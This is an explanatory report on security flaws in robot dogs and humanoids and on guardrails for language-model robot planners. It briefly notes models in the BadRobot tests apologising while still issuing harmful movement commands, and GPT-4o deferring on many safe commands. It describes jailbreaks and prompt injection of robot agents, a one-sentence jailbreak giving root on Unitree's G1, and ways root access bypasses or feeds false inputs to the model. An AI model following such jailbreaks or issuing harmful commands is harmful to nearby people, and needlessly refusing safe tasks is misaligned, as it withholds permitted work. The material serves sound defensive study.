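|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12989 | Missing authentication | Live video, movement, sensor settings and the emergency stop | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-12990 | Improper access control | Video and partial control alongside the real operator, who doesn't notice | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-12991 | Communication that an outsider can intercept and alter | Control of the connection, with the operator shut out | 8.7 |

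The last of these flaws is the most alarming for a robot that moves among people, because the operator may be unable to regain control if the robot does something dangerous. The first flaw already lets an attacker move the robot without logging in, so an attacker who also shut out the operator would remove the most obvious way to stop it.

These scores use CVSS version 4, so comparing them directly with the older 9.8 would be misleading. The scores also differ because the later flaws require the attacker to have access to a nearby network.

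INCIBE listed no solution when it published the flaws. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., December 2026) still quoted that notice as current. The article doesn't mention asking Ghost Robotics about a fix, so the company may have made one without announcing it.

### Is Unitree worse, or just cheaper and more often examined?

More than twice as many of these CVE entries concern Unitree as Ghost Robotics, but the number of known flaws depends partly on how many people look for them. Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. In Laflamme's case, two people could buy a Go2 with their own money and start testing it within days. Few researchers can do the same with a robot built for armed forces. We would therefore expect to know about more flaws in Unitree's robots even if both makers'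 products had equally many.

The flaws in the Vision 60 also suggest that a more specialised product isn't necessarily safer. Its control link had no encryption, whereas Unitree encrypted its Bluetooth set-up, though with a badly chosen key. *Cybersecurity AI* even calls the security of Unitree's G1 the most mature its researchers had seen in commercial robotics. But its comparison doesn't name the robots included in the "industry average", and it says the G1 has no hard-coded secrets despite describing two keys that Unitree built into its robots.

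There are still reasons to criticise Unitree in particular. It has relied on shared secrets for the Go1's login, the Bluetooth set-up, the firmware packages and the G1's configuration files, which looks more like a habit than a series of unrelated mistakes. The records for the Vision 60 describe nothing like Unitree's undisclosed CloudSail connection. UniPwn is also easier to exploit than the Vision 60 flaws of July 2026, because the attacker doesn't have to join a network first.

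The evidence supports the claim that several Unitree models had serious, avoidable flaws, but it doesn't show that the company's robots are less secure than its competitors'. To compare them fairly, one team would have to spend equal time testing similar robots from several makers. None of these investigations did that or covered Spot, so a buyer can't use them to decide whether Spot is more secure than a Go2.

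## Can the chat software give an attacker the whole robot?

The chat software on Unitree's G1 humanoid can give an attacker control of the whole robot. One team gained root access by talking to the robot's language model. Another researcher gained it through an ordinary bug in the program behind the chat feature, without using the model. An attacker who already has root access can also bypass the model, feed it false information or replace it.

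### From one sentence to root access

In *Skynet Starter Kit*, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao of the security firm Darknavy described several attacks on Unitree's humanoids. They gave the talk in December 2025 at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. In one attack, a single spoken or typed sentence jailbroke the robot's *agent*, the software that lets a language model use tools, and the researchers could then run their own commands as root.

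heise's *39C3* identifies the robot as the G1, which uses ChatGPT's language model to turn voice commands into actions. The abstract calls the attack both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. "Jailbreak" fits better, because the sentence reaches the model as a request from the user.

The researchers also call the agent "on-device", which seems to conflict with Mayoral-Vilches's evidence that the G1's language model runs on a remote server. Both can be right if the model writes its reply in the cloud and the agent on the robot acts on that reply. This would explain why the attack gives control of the robot rather than the server.

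The G1's agent evidently had some path from the model's text to system commands, because a jailbroken planner that could only call a fixed list of movements couldn't give an attacker control of the whole robot. The agent may have offered the model a function that was too powerful or run the model's text as code. The abstract and heise's report don't specify which.

Unitree must have made a second mistake by letting the agent's commands run as root. An attacker would have gained much less from the same sentence if the agent had used a restricted account that could only request movements.

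It is therefore a little misleading to blame the language model alone, though it did add a risk. A language model can write almost any text, including commands that the robot's programmers never wrote, which a voice module with fixed phrases, like the one in the Go2 EDU, can't do. The software that receives the model's text has to treat it as untrusted input.

In the short version of their abstract, the researchers say that they could take over "any Unitree G1 robot" connected to the internet, while in the long version they say "any Unitree robot". The narrower claim is safer because the talk's title and heise's report are about humanoids. The researchers don't say in either version that the sentence worked on a Go2. The Go2 also runs code that its language model writes, so someone should test it for the same weakness.

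Taking over distant robots also required a separate flaw in Unitree's cloud management service. Without that flaw, an attacker using the sentence has to be able to speak or type to the robot. An attacker who combines the two gets root access, live video from the camera and control of the speaker, according to Qu and colleagues. The network of thousands of hijacked robots that heise mentions is theoretical, and the team did not demonstrate it.

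The evidence is a conference talk whose abstract gives no firmware version, number of attempts or success rate. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, from the same month, gives some outside support for the general claim. A journalist watched Qu take control of a Unitree humanoid, and the indicator light on the robot's head changed after about a minute, but that doesn't show which flaw was responsible.

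### A chat feature can add risk even if the model behaves well

In August 2026, Laflamme, who had found the two root flaws in the Go2, published two more in the G1 EDU. One of them, CVE-2026-76639, is in chat_go, the program that runs the robot's chat feature.

The program accepts uploads of "knowledge", presumably documents for the assistant to draw on. According to Paganini, the program barely checks the names of uploaded files. A file name can include a path to another folder, so an attacker can place a file almost anywhere on the robot's computer. This error, called *path traversal*, has nothing to do with artificial intelligence. It is dangerous here because another service on the robot runs the files in a certain folder as root.

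VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* lists two more weaknesses that contribute to the attack. The robot passes outside messages into DDS without checking who sent them, and it keeps an encryption key in a file that every account on the computer can read. The attacker needs no password or help from the owner, but must be on a nearby network. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) specifies an Ethernet connection or the robot's own Wi-Fi access point.

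This attack bypasses the language model. The model doesn't have to read the uploaded file or comply with a harmful request, so the attack would work just as well if Unitree replaced the GPT model with one that refused every such request.

Owners who never use the assistant may still be running the vulnerable program. Mayoral-Vilches found that the G1's supervising program starts the chat service along with the others, though he tested earlier firmware and this may have changed.

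Along with the language model, a chat feature adds programs that accept files, store settings and exchange messages with other services. Any of these programs can contain ordinary bugs, as the Go2's block-programming feature did.

In this case, root access gives the attacker control of the whole robot. According to the Russian computer security magazine Xakep, the access is to the G1's locomotion computer, which controls the motors, camera and speakers.

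### UniBLEed: weaknesses in Bluetooth, the cloud and the firmware

Laflamme's second flaw, CVE-2026-76640, lets an attacker start from Bluetooth range. He published both flaws under the name UniBLEed. The Bluetooth attack combines several weaknesses, none of which is enough alone.

| Part of the system | Weakness | What it gave the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | The robot answered set-up requests from devices that had not paired with it | An encrypted copy of the robot's key |
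| Unitree's cloud | The server decrypted the key for any logged-in account, without checking who owned the robot | The key, and with it the protected Wi-Fi set-up functions |
| Firmware | The set-up software did not handle overlong or unexpected text safely | Control of the robot's Wi-Fi connection, then root access |

The first weakness let a stranger get the encrypted key. This looks harmless on its own, because only Unitree held the private key needed for decryption. But the company's server would decrypt the encrypted key for strangers too. Someone who examined only the robot, or only the server, could easily have missed the problem.

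The last step relied on a *buffer overflow*, an error in which a program writes more data than fits in the memory reserved for it and overwrites whatever comes next. Operating systems make such errors harder to exploit by loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. Laflamme got around this by using the chat flaw to find where the Bluetooth program was in memory. The Bluetooth attack he demonstrated therefore needed the chat flaw, although the chat flaw can be exploited on its own.

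INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) gives the chat flaw a CVSS version 4 score of 8.7, and its *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) gives the Bluetooth flaw 7.7. The Bluetooth flaw scores lower only because the attack is rated as more complex. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* also lists the ratings behind both scores.

Both ratings assume that the attacker starts without any privileges. The Unitree account used in the attack doesn't count as one, because anyone could create an account for free. The assumption no longer holds for the route through the cloud, because Unitree has since added the missing ownership check. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. A former user of a second-hand or borrowed robot might have either.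 Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that newer firmware also blocks the chain, but Laflamme hasn't checked this.

The flaws have been demonstrated on a narrower range of robots than some descriptions suggest. Both CVE records name only the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells as a separate model, although Laflamme's title says "any" G1 within Bluetooth range can be rooted. Xakep reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots with the same hardware revision and firmware versions from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. The CVE records list every version up to 1.5.2, which may include untested versions. The Hacker News describes the effect on other Unitree robots as unconfirmed, so UniBLEed isn't yet known to affect the company's robot dogs.

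Like UniPwn, the older Bluetooth attack on Unitree's dogs and humanoids, UniBLEed is wormable. Laflamme tested the spread between robots with only two G1s in one room. The test shows that one robot can carry out the attack on another, but not how far an infection would travel through a warehouse, where robots move around, switch off and run different firmware.

To infect another robot, a compromised robot also needs that robot's key. While the cloud supplied keys to any account, a worm could in principle have collected them as it spread. The ownership check blocks the version that Laflamme demonstrated. A fleet might still be more exposed than unrelated robots if its operator links all the machines to one account, because an attacker who gained access to that account could probably request every key.

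### Why root access makes a jailbreak unnecessary

With root access, an attacker can send commands directly to the motion controller. These commands bypass the planner, so it can't reject them.

The attacker can also make the robot do things outside the planner's function list. Darknavy's researchers demonstrated this at the congress by altering the motion software of the G1 Air, the cheaper version of the robot. Unitree restricts the G1 Air's movements and hides the relevant code inside a custom virtual machine with around 80 instructions. According to heise, the team took two weeks to work out how the virtual machine functioned and then changed the firmware. They unlocked the restricted movements and had the robot throw hard punches at a test dummy when it heard a codeword. Because the change was in the motion software, below the planner, a planner could not have blocked it. By comparison,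 the same team needed only one sentence to get from the chat agent to root access.

Laflamme, whom Paganini quotes, says an attacker with root access could also listen and watch through the robot, make it say obscene things in public, replace its onboard image-recognition model, interfere with its perception or switch off collision detection. He adds that the robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg) and could seriously hurt a child. He did not try these attacks, but none of them requires going through the language model.

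An attacker may still want to use the model, for example to hold a conversation or interpret camera images, and can do so in several ways without a jailbreak.

An attacker with root access can replace the system prompt if the robot stores it or sends it with each request. The model then receives the attacker's text as its standing instructions, much as the Reachy did when researchers rewrote its personality through an unprotected settings page. If the maker's server adds the prompt instead, root access on the robot isn't enough to change it.

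An attacker with root access can still falsify the model's inputs. Suppose a model planning the robot's movements is told to send it down a corridor only if nobody is there. The attacker can show the model an old picture of the empty corridor while someone is standing in it. The model then follows its instructions and sends the robot into that person. Training the model to behave well can't prevent this, because its decision was correct for the picture it received.

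The attacker can also change the output by altering the software that carries out the planner's function calls, so that the call for "sit" does something else. In the *BadRobot* experiments, models produced an apology to the user along with the command for the harmful movement. With the altered software, the robot would move even if the model refused in both its words and its function calls.

If the maker's model still refuses to help with something like tracking a particular person, the attacker can send the camera images to a different model. Some models have little safety training left, such as the altered version of Qwen that Steinberg and Gal tested. The refusal adds some work for the attacker but doesn't protect the person.

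Root access has limits. A robot may have safeguards that its main computer can't override, such as a separate safety controller or an emergency stop that cuts power to the motors. An attacker may also have root access on one of a robot's computers but not on the one that controls movement. This second limit makes little difference on the G1 EDU, because Laflamme's attacks reach the locomotion computer.

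### What model alignment can and cannot protect

Alignment protects people when an attacker has to go through the model to cause harm, and the rest of the robot gives the model true information and carries out its answers unchanged. In an otherwise secure robot, a model that recognises harmful requests is a safeguard when a bystander can only talk to the robot, or when a child asks it to do something dangerous.

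It might also have stopped the attack from the congress, since a better model might have refused to issue the system command. But this is a poor place to rely on refusals. Suppose a model refuses 99% of such attempts and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ,

which is about 63% for 100 attempts. Real attempts aren't fully independent, so the figure is only an illustration. The consequences matter more than the exact number. If a model wrongly agrees to one dangerous movement, the robot makes one dangerous movement, and the model may well refuse the next. If it wrongly agrees to run one system command as root, the attacker can change the software and never has to ask again.

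Alignment does not protect against CVE-2026-76639 or the Bluetooth attack, because neither involves a decision by the model. A high refusal rate on a jailbreak test is therefore no evidence that a robot can resist these attacks, or that it has not already been compromised. An attacker with root access can stream video from the camera without changing the chat feature, so an owner who tests the assistant with harmful requests will still hear the usual refusals.

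Even if Unitree had fixed every software flaw in the Go2, the jailbreaks by Robey and colleagues could still have worked, because they used the robot's functions as its makers intended.

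## How common are these flaws, and have they led to harm?

Researchers have published hundreds of flaws in robots, but there is little public evidence that anyone has used them to hurt people. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis of data up to 16 November.

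| Records | Finding | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,134 assessed records | An attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 | 79.1% |
| 1,134 assessed records | An attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 | 0.7% |
| 255 robot records | The flaw works over a network, without a login or any action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| 255 robot records | There is confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
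| 255 robot records | The flaw could seriously affect physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

If the 255 robot records are part of the 1,134, they make up less than a quarter of the total, and the rest concern drones and AI software. The figure of 167 is more relevant to robot owners than the total.

That doesn't mean strangers on the internet can reach two-thirds of robots. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software for Universal Robots' arms, that an attacker can exploit over a network without a password. The attack works only if the owner has switched on a particular service and the attacker can reach it. Universal Robots says it doesn't design its products for direct access from the internet, so an outsider would usually have to break into the factory's network first.

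For the other half of the robot records, the group has no confirmed evidence of a fix, but some makers may have fixed a flaw without announcing it. Even a published fix protects only the robots whose owners install it. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked thousands of websites after a serious flaw in autumn 2026. About 96% of sites had the fix after two days when a hosting company installed updates for its customers, compared with only 23% after two weeks when owners had to install updates themselves. Robots differ from web servers, but many also depend on their owners to remember to update them.

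### Who made the judgements?

The figure of 81 flaws that could affect physical safety is best read as an informed opinion. The Robotic Hacking Community stresses that the figure comes from its own analysis and is not a count of proven attacks. The account in Modern Robotics & A.I. doesn't explain how the group chose its records, what it counted as a serious effect, or whether two people rated each flaw independently.

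The group also has close ties to VicOne, a security vendor that benefits from concern about robots. VicOne was behind the flyer demonstration with a robot dog and helped to build the database. According to *robotichackingcommunity*, the group's profile on the hacking-contest website CTFtime, the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory organise the group's Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* understates the connection by calling the Community a "vendor-neutral program" that VicOne supports.

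VicOne (2026) used findings from the group's event at DEF CON to develop a free extension for a robot simulator. The company also assigns CVE numbers to robot flaws under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. It can therefore find a flaw, number it, help count it and sell protection against it.

The figures could still be correct. Outsiders can presumably check the access figures against each flaw's CVSS ratings. The 81 safety judgements are harder to check, and that figure is also the most useful one in a sales pitch.

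### Why the count doesn't give the risk per robot

A buyer would like to know something like this:

yearly risk per robot = robots that attackers use to cause harm in a year / robots in use.

The database contains neither number. It counts published flaws, so the total depends on how hard people look for them, as with the comparison between Unitree and Ghost Robotics. According to IPinfo, the US vulnerability database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month in October and November 2026, about four times the monthly average for 2025. AI tools have made finding flaws much faster, so the number of robot records could rise steeply even if robots became safer.

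Databases also differ in what they count as a flaw. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, by the Spanish security firm Alias Robotics, announced an earlier collection of more than 280 flaws, compared with 255 robot records in the new database. Alias Robotics also counted weaknesses, which are errors that may not be exploitable, so the lower number in the new database doesn't mean that robots now have fewer flaws.

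A single record in the database can cover one rare machine or a whole fleet. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that Makris, one of the researchers behind UniPwn, found the same root password on every Yarbo robot mower, which gave him control of all the company's active mowers worldwide. A company that made seven different mistakes in a robot with fifty customers would have more records than Yarbo would for this flaw.

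### Attacks, demonstrations and alarming headlines

Published work on the security of the Go1, Go2 and Vision 60 consists mainly of vulnerability records and demonstrations. The investigations by Makris, Laflamme and others don't document any case of a criminal taking over a deployed robot dog, and Robey and colleagues staged the jailbreaks they reported. These researchers were looking for flaws rather than victims, so such an attack may have happened without appearing in their work.

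The closest case to a real attack involves the Go1. Unitree says that hackers obtained the key to its remote-access service, but they may have been the researchers who published the flaw.

Home robots provide better evidence that outsiders can reach machines in use. Attackers reportedly hijacked Ecovacs robot vacuums in 2024. In February 2026, engineer Sammy Azdoufal tried to build his own remote control for a DJI vacuum and accidentally gained access to 6,700 of them worldwide. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, he could see live video and floor plans, and he reported the problem to DJI. Azdoufal meant no harm, but an attacker could have made the same discovery.

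Such cases are easy to overstate. A researcher who studied Shark's robot vacuums saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in 24 hours, and about 674,000 of them replied in a way associated with the vulnerable function. Modern Robotics & A.I. points out that these vacuums were merely visible on the network. The researcher took control of only one, which he had bought himself, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

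The security firm IOActive (2026) says its researchers found nearly 50 flaws in robots from several makers in 2017. A year later, they infected two humanoid models, NAO and Pepper, with experimental *ransomware*, a program that disables a machine until its owner pays. They showed that criminals could make money from such an attack, but did not show that any had tried.

Security companies and journalists sometimes blur the difference:

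- TechRadar's headline about the PolyScope flaw describes industrial robots as "targeted by malware". Its article reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no public exploitation.
- Tech Jacks Solutions' *Unauthenticated Command Injection in OT Robot OS Exposes Industrial Systems* (2026) gives a flaw a severity of 9.5 while listing the maker and the product as unconfirmed. An owner can't check whether such an alert applies to their robot.
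- Rankiteo's *Unitree*, from a company that rates others' security, attaches the label "Attack that could injure or kill people" to an article on data security in robots. It classifies the same entry as a vulnerability.
- VicOne counted more than 20 "incidents and vulnerability disclosures" in 18 months, without giving separate totals for the two.

Even a published exploit is weak evidence of an attack. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) describes how the security firm VulnCheck reviews programs that supposedly exploit known flaws. The most common reason its reviewers reject a GitHub repository is that it contains no exploit code.

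### Would anyone notice an attack?

Systems that detect attacks on connected devices are poorly suited to detecting attacks on robots. Between September 2025 and August 2026, the security company Zscaler blocked more than 7.4 million malware transactions involving connected devices. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (2026) reports that routers and cameras received over 93% of the attacks aimed at a specific type of device. The other types it names are gateways and video recorders.

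Robots may be missing from this list because attackers ignore them, there are too few of them, or Zscaler files them under another type. The data also come from Zscaler's customers, who are mostly organisations, and would not include a stranger's Bluetooth connection to a Go2, because it would not pass through a company's internet filter.

Many attackers have no interest in moving a robot. Mirai, which accounted for 92.9% of the different malware files that Zscaler observed, infects devices and uses them to flood websites with traffic. A robot dog with an ordinary Linux computer could in principle be used this way while walking normally, and its owner might notice only a slower internet connection.

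CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Radical Notion's *uvd-robots uvd robots Vulnerabilities* lists seven flaws in UVD's mobile robots with an average CVSS score of 8.7, and none of them is in the catalogue. This is only mildly reassuring, because a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has detected an attack, worked out which flaw the attacker used and reported it. Few owners of mobile robots have the staff to do this.

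Attacks can also look like accidents. If a robot dog runs into a child, a witness can't tell whether it had a software fault, misread its sensors or followed an attacker's command. An investigator would need the robot's logs, but an attacker with root access can change or delete them, and false sensor readings can make even unaltered logs misleading. Manufacturers could make such incidents much easier to investigate by storing a copy of every movement command and its source where the robot's main computer can't alter it.

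New EU rules may produce better records. Since September 2026, makers have had to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, according to CyBeats (2026), which sells software for managing such reports. The rules won't help with attacks that neither the maker nor the owner notices.

### What makes a hijacked robot dangerous?

In a collision, a robot's weight and speed matter most. Its energy of motion is

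E = ½mv²,

where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. At a slow walk of 1 metre per second, a 15 kg Go2 has 7.5 joules of energy, and a Yarbo mower, which weighs over 200 pounds (about 90 kg), has at least 45. At 3 metres per second, a 15 kg robot would have 67.5 joules, more than the slow mower. A limit on speed that the main computer can't override would therefore protect people more than a modest reduction in weight.

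The formula leaves out what the robot carries. A mower's blades can maim someone at any walking speed, and a robot dog with an arm or a load can do things that one without either can't. A light robot can also trip a person at the top of a staircase.

Cameras and microphones can make a robot dangerous without physical contact. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, emphasises that these robots combine them with radios, cloud connections and the ability to move. Makris could obtain Yarbo owners' locations, email addresses and Wi-Fi passwords. He located three mowers near an important power plant, and one of them seemed to belong to a nuclear security analyst, for whom the camera may be a bigger concern than the blades.

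A trained operator nearby can limit the damage by stopping the robot, unless the attacker has locked the operator out, which one flaw in the Vision 60's app allows. An attack on a fleet can do more damage, because robots of the same model usually share the same flaws and one operator can't stop twenty robots at once.

These considerations matter particularly for police and armed forces. Nottinghamshire Police began testing a Go2, and Modern Robotics & A.I. shows a Vision 60 on a simulated route mission for the US Air Force in April 2023. Police and armed forces attract attackers who are more skilled and more motivated than someone who hacks a household robot for fun. They also use robots in places where a leaked video or a robot that stops at the wrong moment can endanger people, but they can afford trained operators and isolated networks. The flaws show what could go wrong in these deployments,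 but they are not evidence that an attacker has taken control of a police or military robot.

### Why a CVSS score is not a chance of injury

For one robot over a given period, the chance of injury from an attack is roughly

P(injury) = P(attack) × P(takeover, given an attack) × P(injury, given a takeover).

CVSS mostly measures the middle term, though its score isn't a probability. Another score, EPSS, estimates the first term as the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. For the hidden remote access in Yarbo's mowers, Vulners lists a CVSS score of 9.8 but an EPSS estimate well below 1%. That estimate may be too low, since EPSS relies on data about detected attacks.

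Two flaws in wheeled transport robots from the Danish company MiR show how poorly CVSS scores reflect the last term. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10279* (2020) concerns insecure default settings in the robots' operating system. It has the highest possible score, 10, although its description doesn't mention movement. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020) concerns built-in login details for the control dashboard, which let an attacker drive the robot remotely. The second flaw could lead to an injury much more directly, but it can't score higher than the first.

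The score of 10 may be right, since an attacker might also use the first flaw to reach the motors. However, the score would be the same whether the computer was in a cupboard or in a vehicle that shares a corridor with people. Version 4 of CVSS has optional safety ratings, but the basic scores that databases usually publish don't include them.

Alias Robotics has proposed a separate Robot Vulnerability Scoring System that takes safety into account and could help makers decide which flaws to fix first. Estimating the chance of injury would still require information about each workplace, because the same MiR robot is much less dangerous in an empty warehouse than in a busy hospital.

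## Which defences work?

For language-model planners, the best results so far have come from checks outside the planner, which stopped nearly all harmful plans in some tests. An attacker with root access can switch these checks off, so a robot also needs protected networks, keys and updates, and a few limits built into its hardware to reduce the harm it can do if hijacked.

The easiest defence is to give the planner fewer functions. For example, Unitree could remove the function that turns off the Go2's obstacle avoidance and have the robot refuse any code that calls a function outside an approved list. A jailbroken planner could still misuse ordinary walking.

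Other proposed defences supervise the planner. The survey by Huang and colleagues covers hardened prompts, oversight by additional language models, and formal rules that software enforces while the robot runs. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026) cites AutoRT, a system for directing many robots, in which a language model filters proposed tasks using a written "robot constitution". An attacker who can manipulate the planner may also be able to manipulate a language model that supervises it.

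### RoboGuard: from general rules to a particular room

RoboGuard reduces this risk by never giving its language model the user's request. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues developed it after several of them had worked on the RoboPAIR attack, and described it in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025).

The robot's designer first writes general rules. In the main tests, these were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas. The designer also describes the functions the planner can call.

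While the robot works, it builds a map of places, objects and the connections between them. RoboGuard's language model, which was GPT-4o in the tests, reasons step by step through the rules and the map. It then writes constraints for the current scene in *linear temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about the order of events. An ordinary program checks the planner's proposed actions against these constraints.

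Suppose the map contains a corridor, a freshly mopped kitchen and a plant in the kitchen. The user asks the robot to check the plant, and the planner proposes to go to the corridor, go to the kitchen and inspect the plant. From the rule about hazardous areas, RoboGuard's model might derive

G ¬goto(kitchen),

where G means "always" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to the kitchen. The checking program turns the constraint into a small state machine that starts in an "allowed" state. The trip to the corridor leaves it there. The trip to the kitchen moves it to a "violated" state that it can't leave, so the plan fails. If the plant were in the corridor, the same kind of plan would pass.

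The wording of the request does not affect this check, because the plan would still contain the kitchen even if a user called the trip a film scene. But the constraint covers only the destinations named in the plan, so the navigation software must also treat the kitchen as closed when it chooses a route.

Constraints can also involve time. For example, the robot can go to an emergency exit but must leave again later, a rule that obstacle avoidance can't express.

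Ravichandran and colleagues describe RoboGuard as following the user's plan as far as safety allows, but their published algorithm passes the whole plan if it satisfies every safety constraint and otherwise returns only the constraints. They prove that the result always satisfies the constraints, but not that the constraints are the right ones. The remaining failures came from the language model, which has to identify, for example, a hammer as a possible weapon as well as a tool.

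### What RoboGuard stopped, and what it cost

The researchers tested RoboGuard with a GPT-4o planner and the seven harmful actions from the earlier Jackal study. They wrote ten versions of the request for each action and tried each version on three kinds of simulated map, for 210 trials per attack.

| Attack | Harmful plans without RoboGuard | Harmful plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
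| Fixed template | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |

On a physical Jackal, RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts without RoboGuard and in none with it. With so few trials, the true success rate with RoboGuard could still be as high as about 10%, so the physical test adds confidence mainly because it agrees with the simulation.

In one physical trial, a user wanted the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map was empty at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that kept it away from them. This means that a person the robot fails to detect gets no protection. The researchers acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that false sensor data could make it fail.

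Step-by-step reasoning lowered RoboPAIR's success rate on the office maps from 12.8% to 4.3%. Without this reasoning, the rate rose to 25.7% when the researchers made the model's output more random.

RoboGuard let the robot complete all ten safe tasks in an indoor test, but this is weak evidence of how often it would block harmless requests. The tasks included counting chairs, inspecting a plant and finding a lost computer, and none required the robot to approach a person. A guard that kept the robot away from everyone would also have passed, but it would be useless on a robot that hands people their medicine. RoboGuard also blocked no safe tasks in a separate test with rules for disaster response, where the safe tasks included helping people. In that test, RoboPAIR attacks succeeded in 2.5% of trials with the guard and 97.5% without it.

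Each check takes one call to a language model and uses about 4,330 tokens, the word fragments that such models process. Ravichandran and colleagues point out that the attacks use far more, between about 20,000 and 53,000 tokens. But an attacker may be able to reuse a prompt after creating it once, while the robot must spend tokens on every plan it checks. The researchers consider the guard fast enough for continuous use but don't report the delay in seconds.

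### SafeGate: should the robot attempt the task?

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* criticises RoboGuard for filtering plans beforehand without continuously supervising their execution. SafeGate checks the request first, then filters the plan and continuously supervises its execution. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into six stages.

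1. A language model looks for hazards in the task, the surroundings and the needs of the person the robot is serving. These include hazards that appear only after the robot has finished, such as an object left where someone could trip over it. The model also lists missing information.
2. Software matches each hazard to a template in a library written by people. The library draws on ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots.
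3. A program with fixed rules makes the decision. It rejects the request if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It defers, usually by asking a question, if it lacks important information or has no template for a hazard. Otherwise it authorises the task.
4. For an authorised task, the software combines the matching templates into a *task safety contract*, a list of conditions for the robot to keep.
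5. A verifier works through the plan before the robot moves and predicts whether any step would break the contract.
6. A monitor checks the contract again during execution and stops the robot at the first violation. The planner can't override the stop.

The contract contains three kinds of condition. If the robot is carrying hot tea past the mopped kitchen, an *invariant* might require it to stay out of the kitchen throughout. A *guard* might allow it to release the cup only above a table, and an *abort condition* might stop it if a child comes too close.

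The main test covered only the first three stages. It used about 230 commands, of which 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe, and the rest were too ambiguous to classify. SELP, in the table below, is another method that checks plans against formal constraints. The two ordinary language models were told to judge the commands themselves.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
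| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% |

RoboGuard's 39% is consistent with the 2.3% in its own study, because Obi and colleagues tested whether it would reject unsafe or badly specified household commands, while its developers tested it on plans for deliberate harm. SafeGate also had some advantage, because the same team created the benchmark and the first hazard templates. The comparison still shows that a guard can miss hazards for which nobody wrote a rule. It also suggests that RoboGuard refuses harmless requests more often than its developers found in their ten tasks.

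SafeGate did worse on the ambiguous commands, where the right response was to ask for more information. It did so in only 28.3% of these cases, compared with 91.3% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was also too cautious with safe commands, deferring on 48.2% of them.

In a second test, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks in a simulated home, while RoboGuard let 28 through. A system that refused everything would also have blocked all 30, so this test doesn't measure usefulness. The team also tried the later stages on a physical robot but reports only qualitative results and doesn't say how long the checks take.

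### A warning, a memory and a tape measure

In *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems*, Zhang and colleagues combined three simpler measures. They warned the model in the system prompt that the human instruction might come from an attacker, and required it to state whether it thought so. They also gave the model a record of its previous commands and the results, and used a program to check each forward movement against the robot's LiDAR.

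The program allows a movement of length *d* only if

l(θ) − |d| ≥ s

for every direction θ within a set angle of the robot's heading. Here *l* is the measured distance to the nearest obstacle in that direction, and *s* is a safety margin. If the nearest obstacle is 1.5 metres away and the margin is 0.3 metres, the robot may move up to 1.2 metres. When a movement fails the check, the software asks the model for another, and ends the mission if three retries also fail. Turning always passes, which seems reasonable for a small wheeled robot but less so for a robot dog with an arm.

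The researchers used the mission score described earlier, on which a completed trial counts as 1.

| Test | Injected instructions | Score without defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Openly destructive | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Simulation | Goal hijacking | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Pioneer robot | Openly destructive | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| Pioneer robot | Goal hijacking | 0.25 | 0.32 |

In the simulation, the defence restored the score under destructive instructions to its level without an attack. It helped much less against goal hijacking. This may be because the distance check blocks an order to drive into an obstacle but allows a clear path in the wrong direction. The study tested the three measures only together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

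The warning alone would be weak protection. Even with the full defence, the model recognised only 30% of the destructive instructions and 32% of the goal hijacks. Over 90% of the instructions it flagged were real attacks, so it missed attacks much more often than it raised false alarms.

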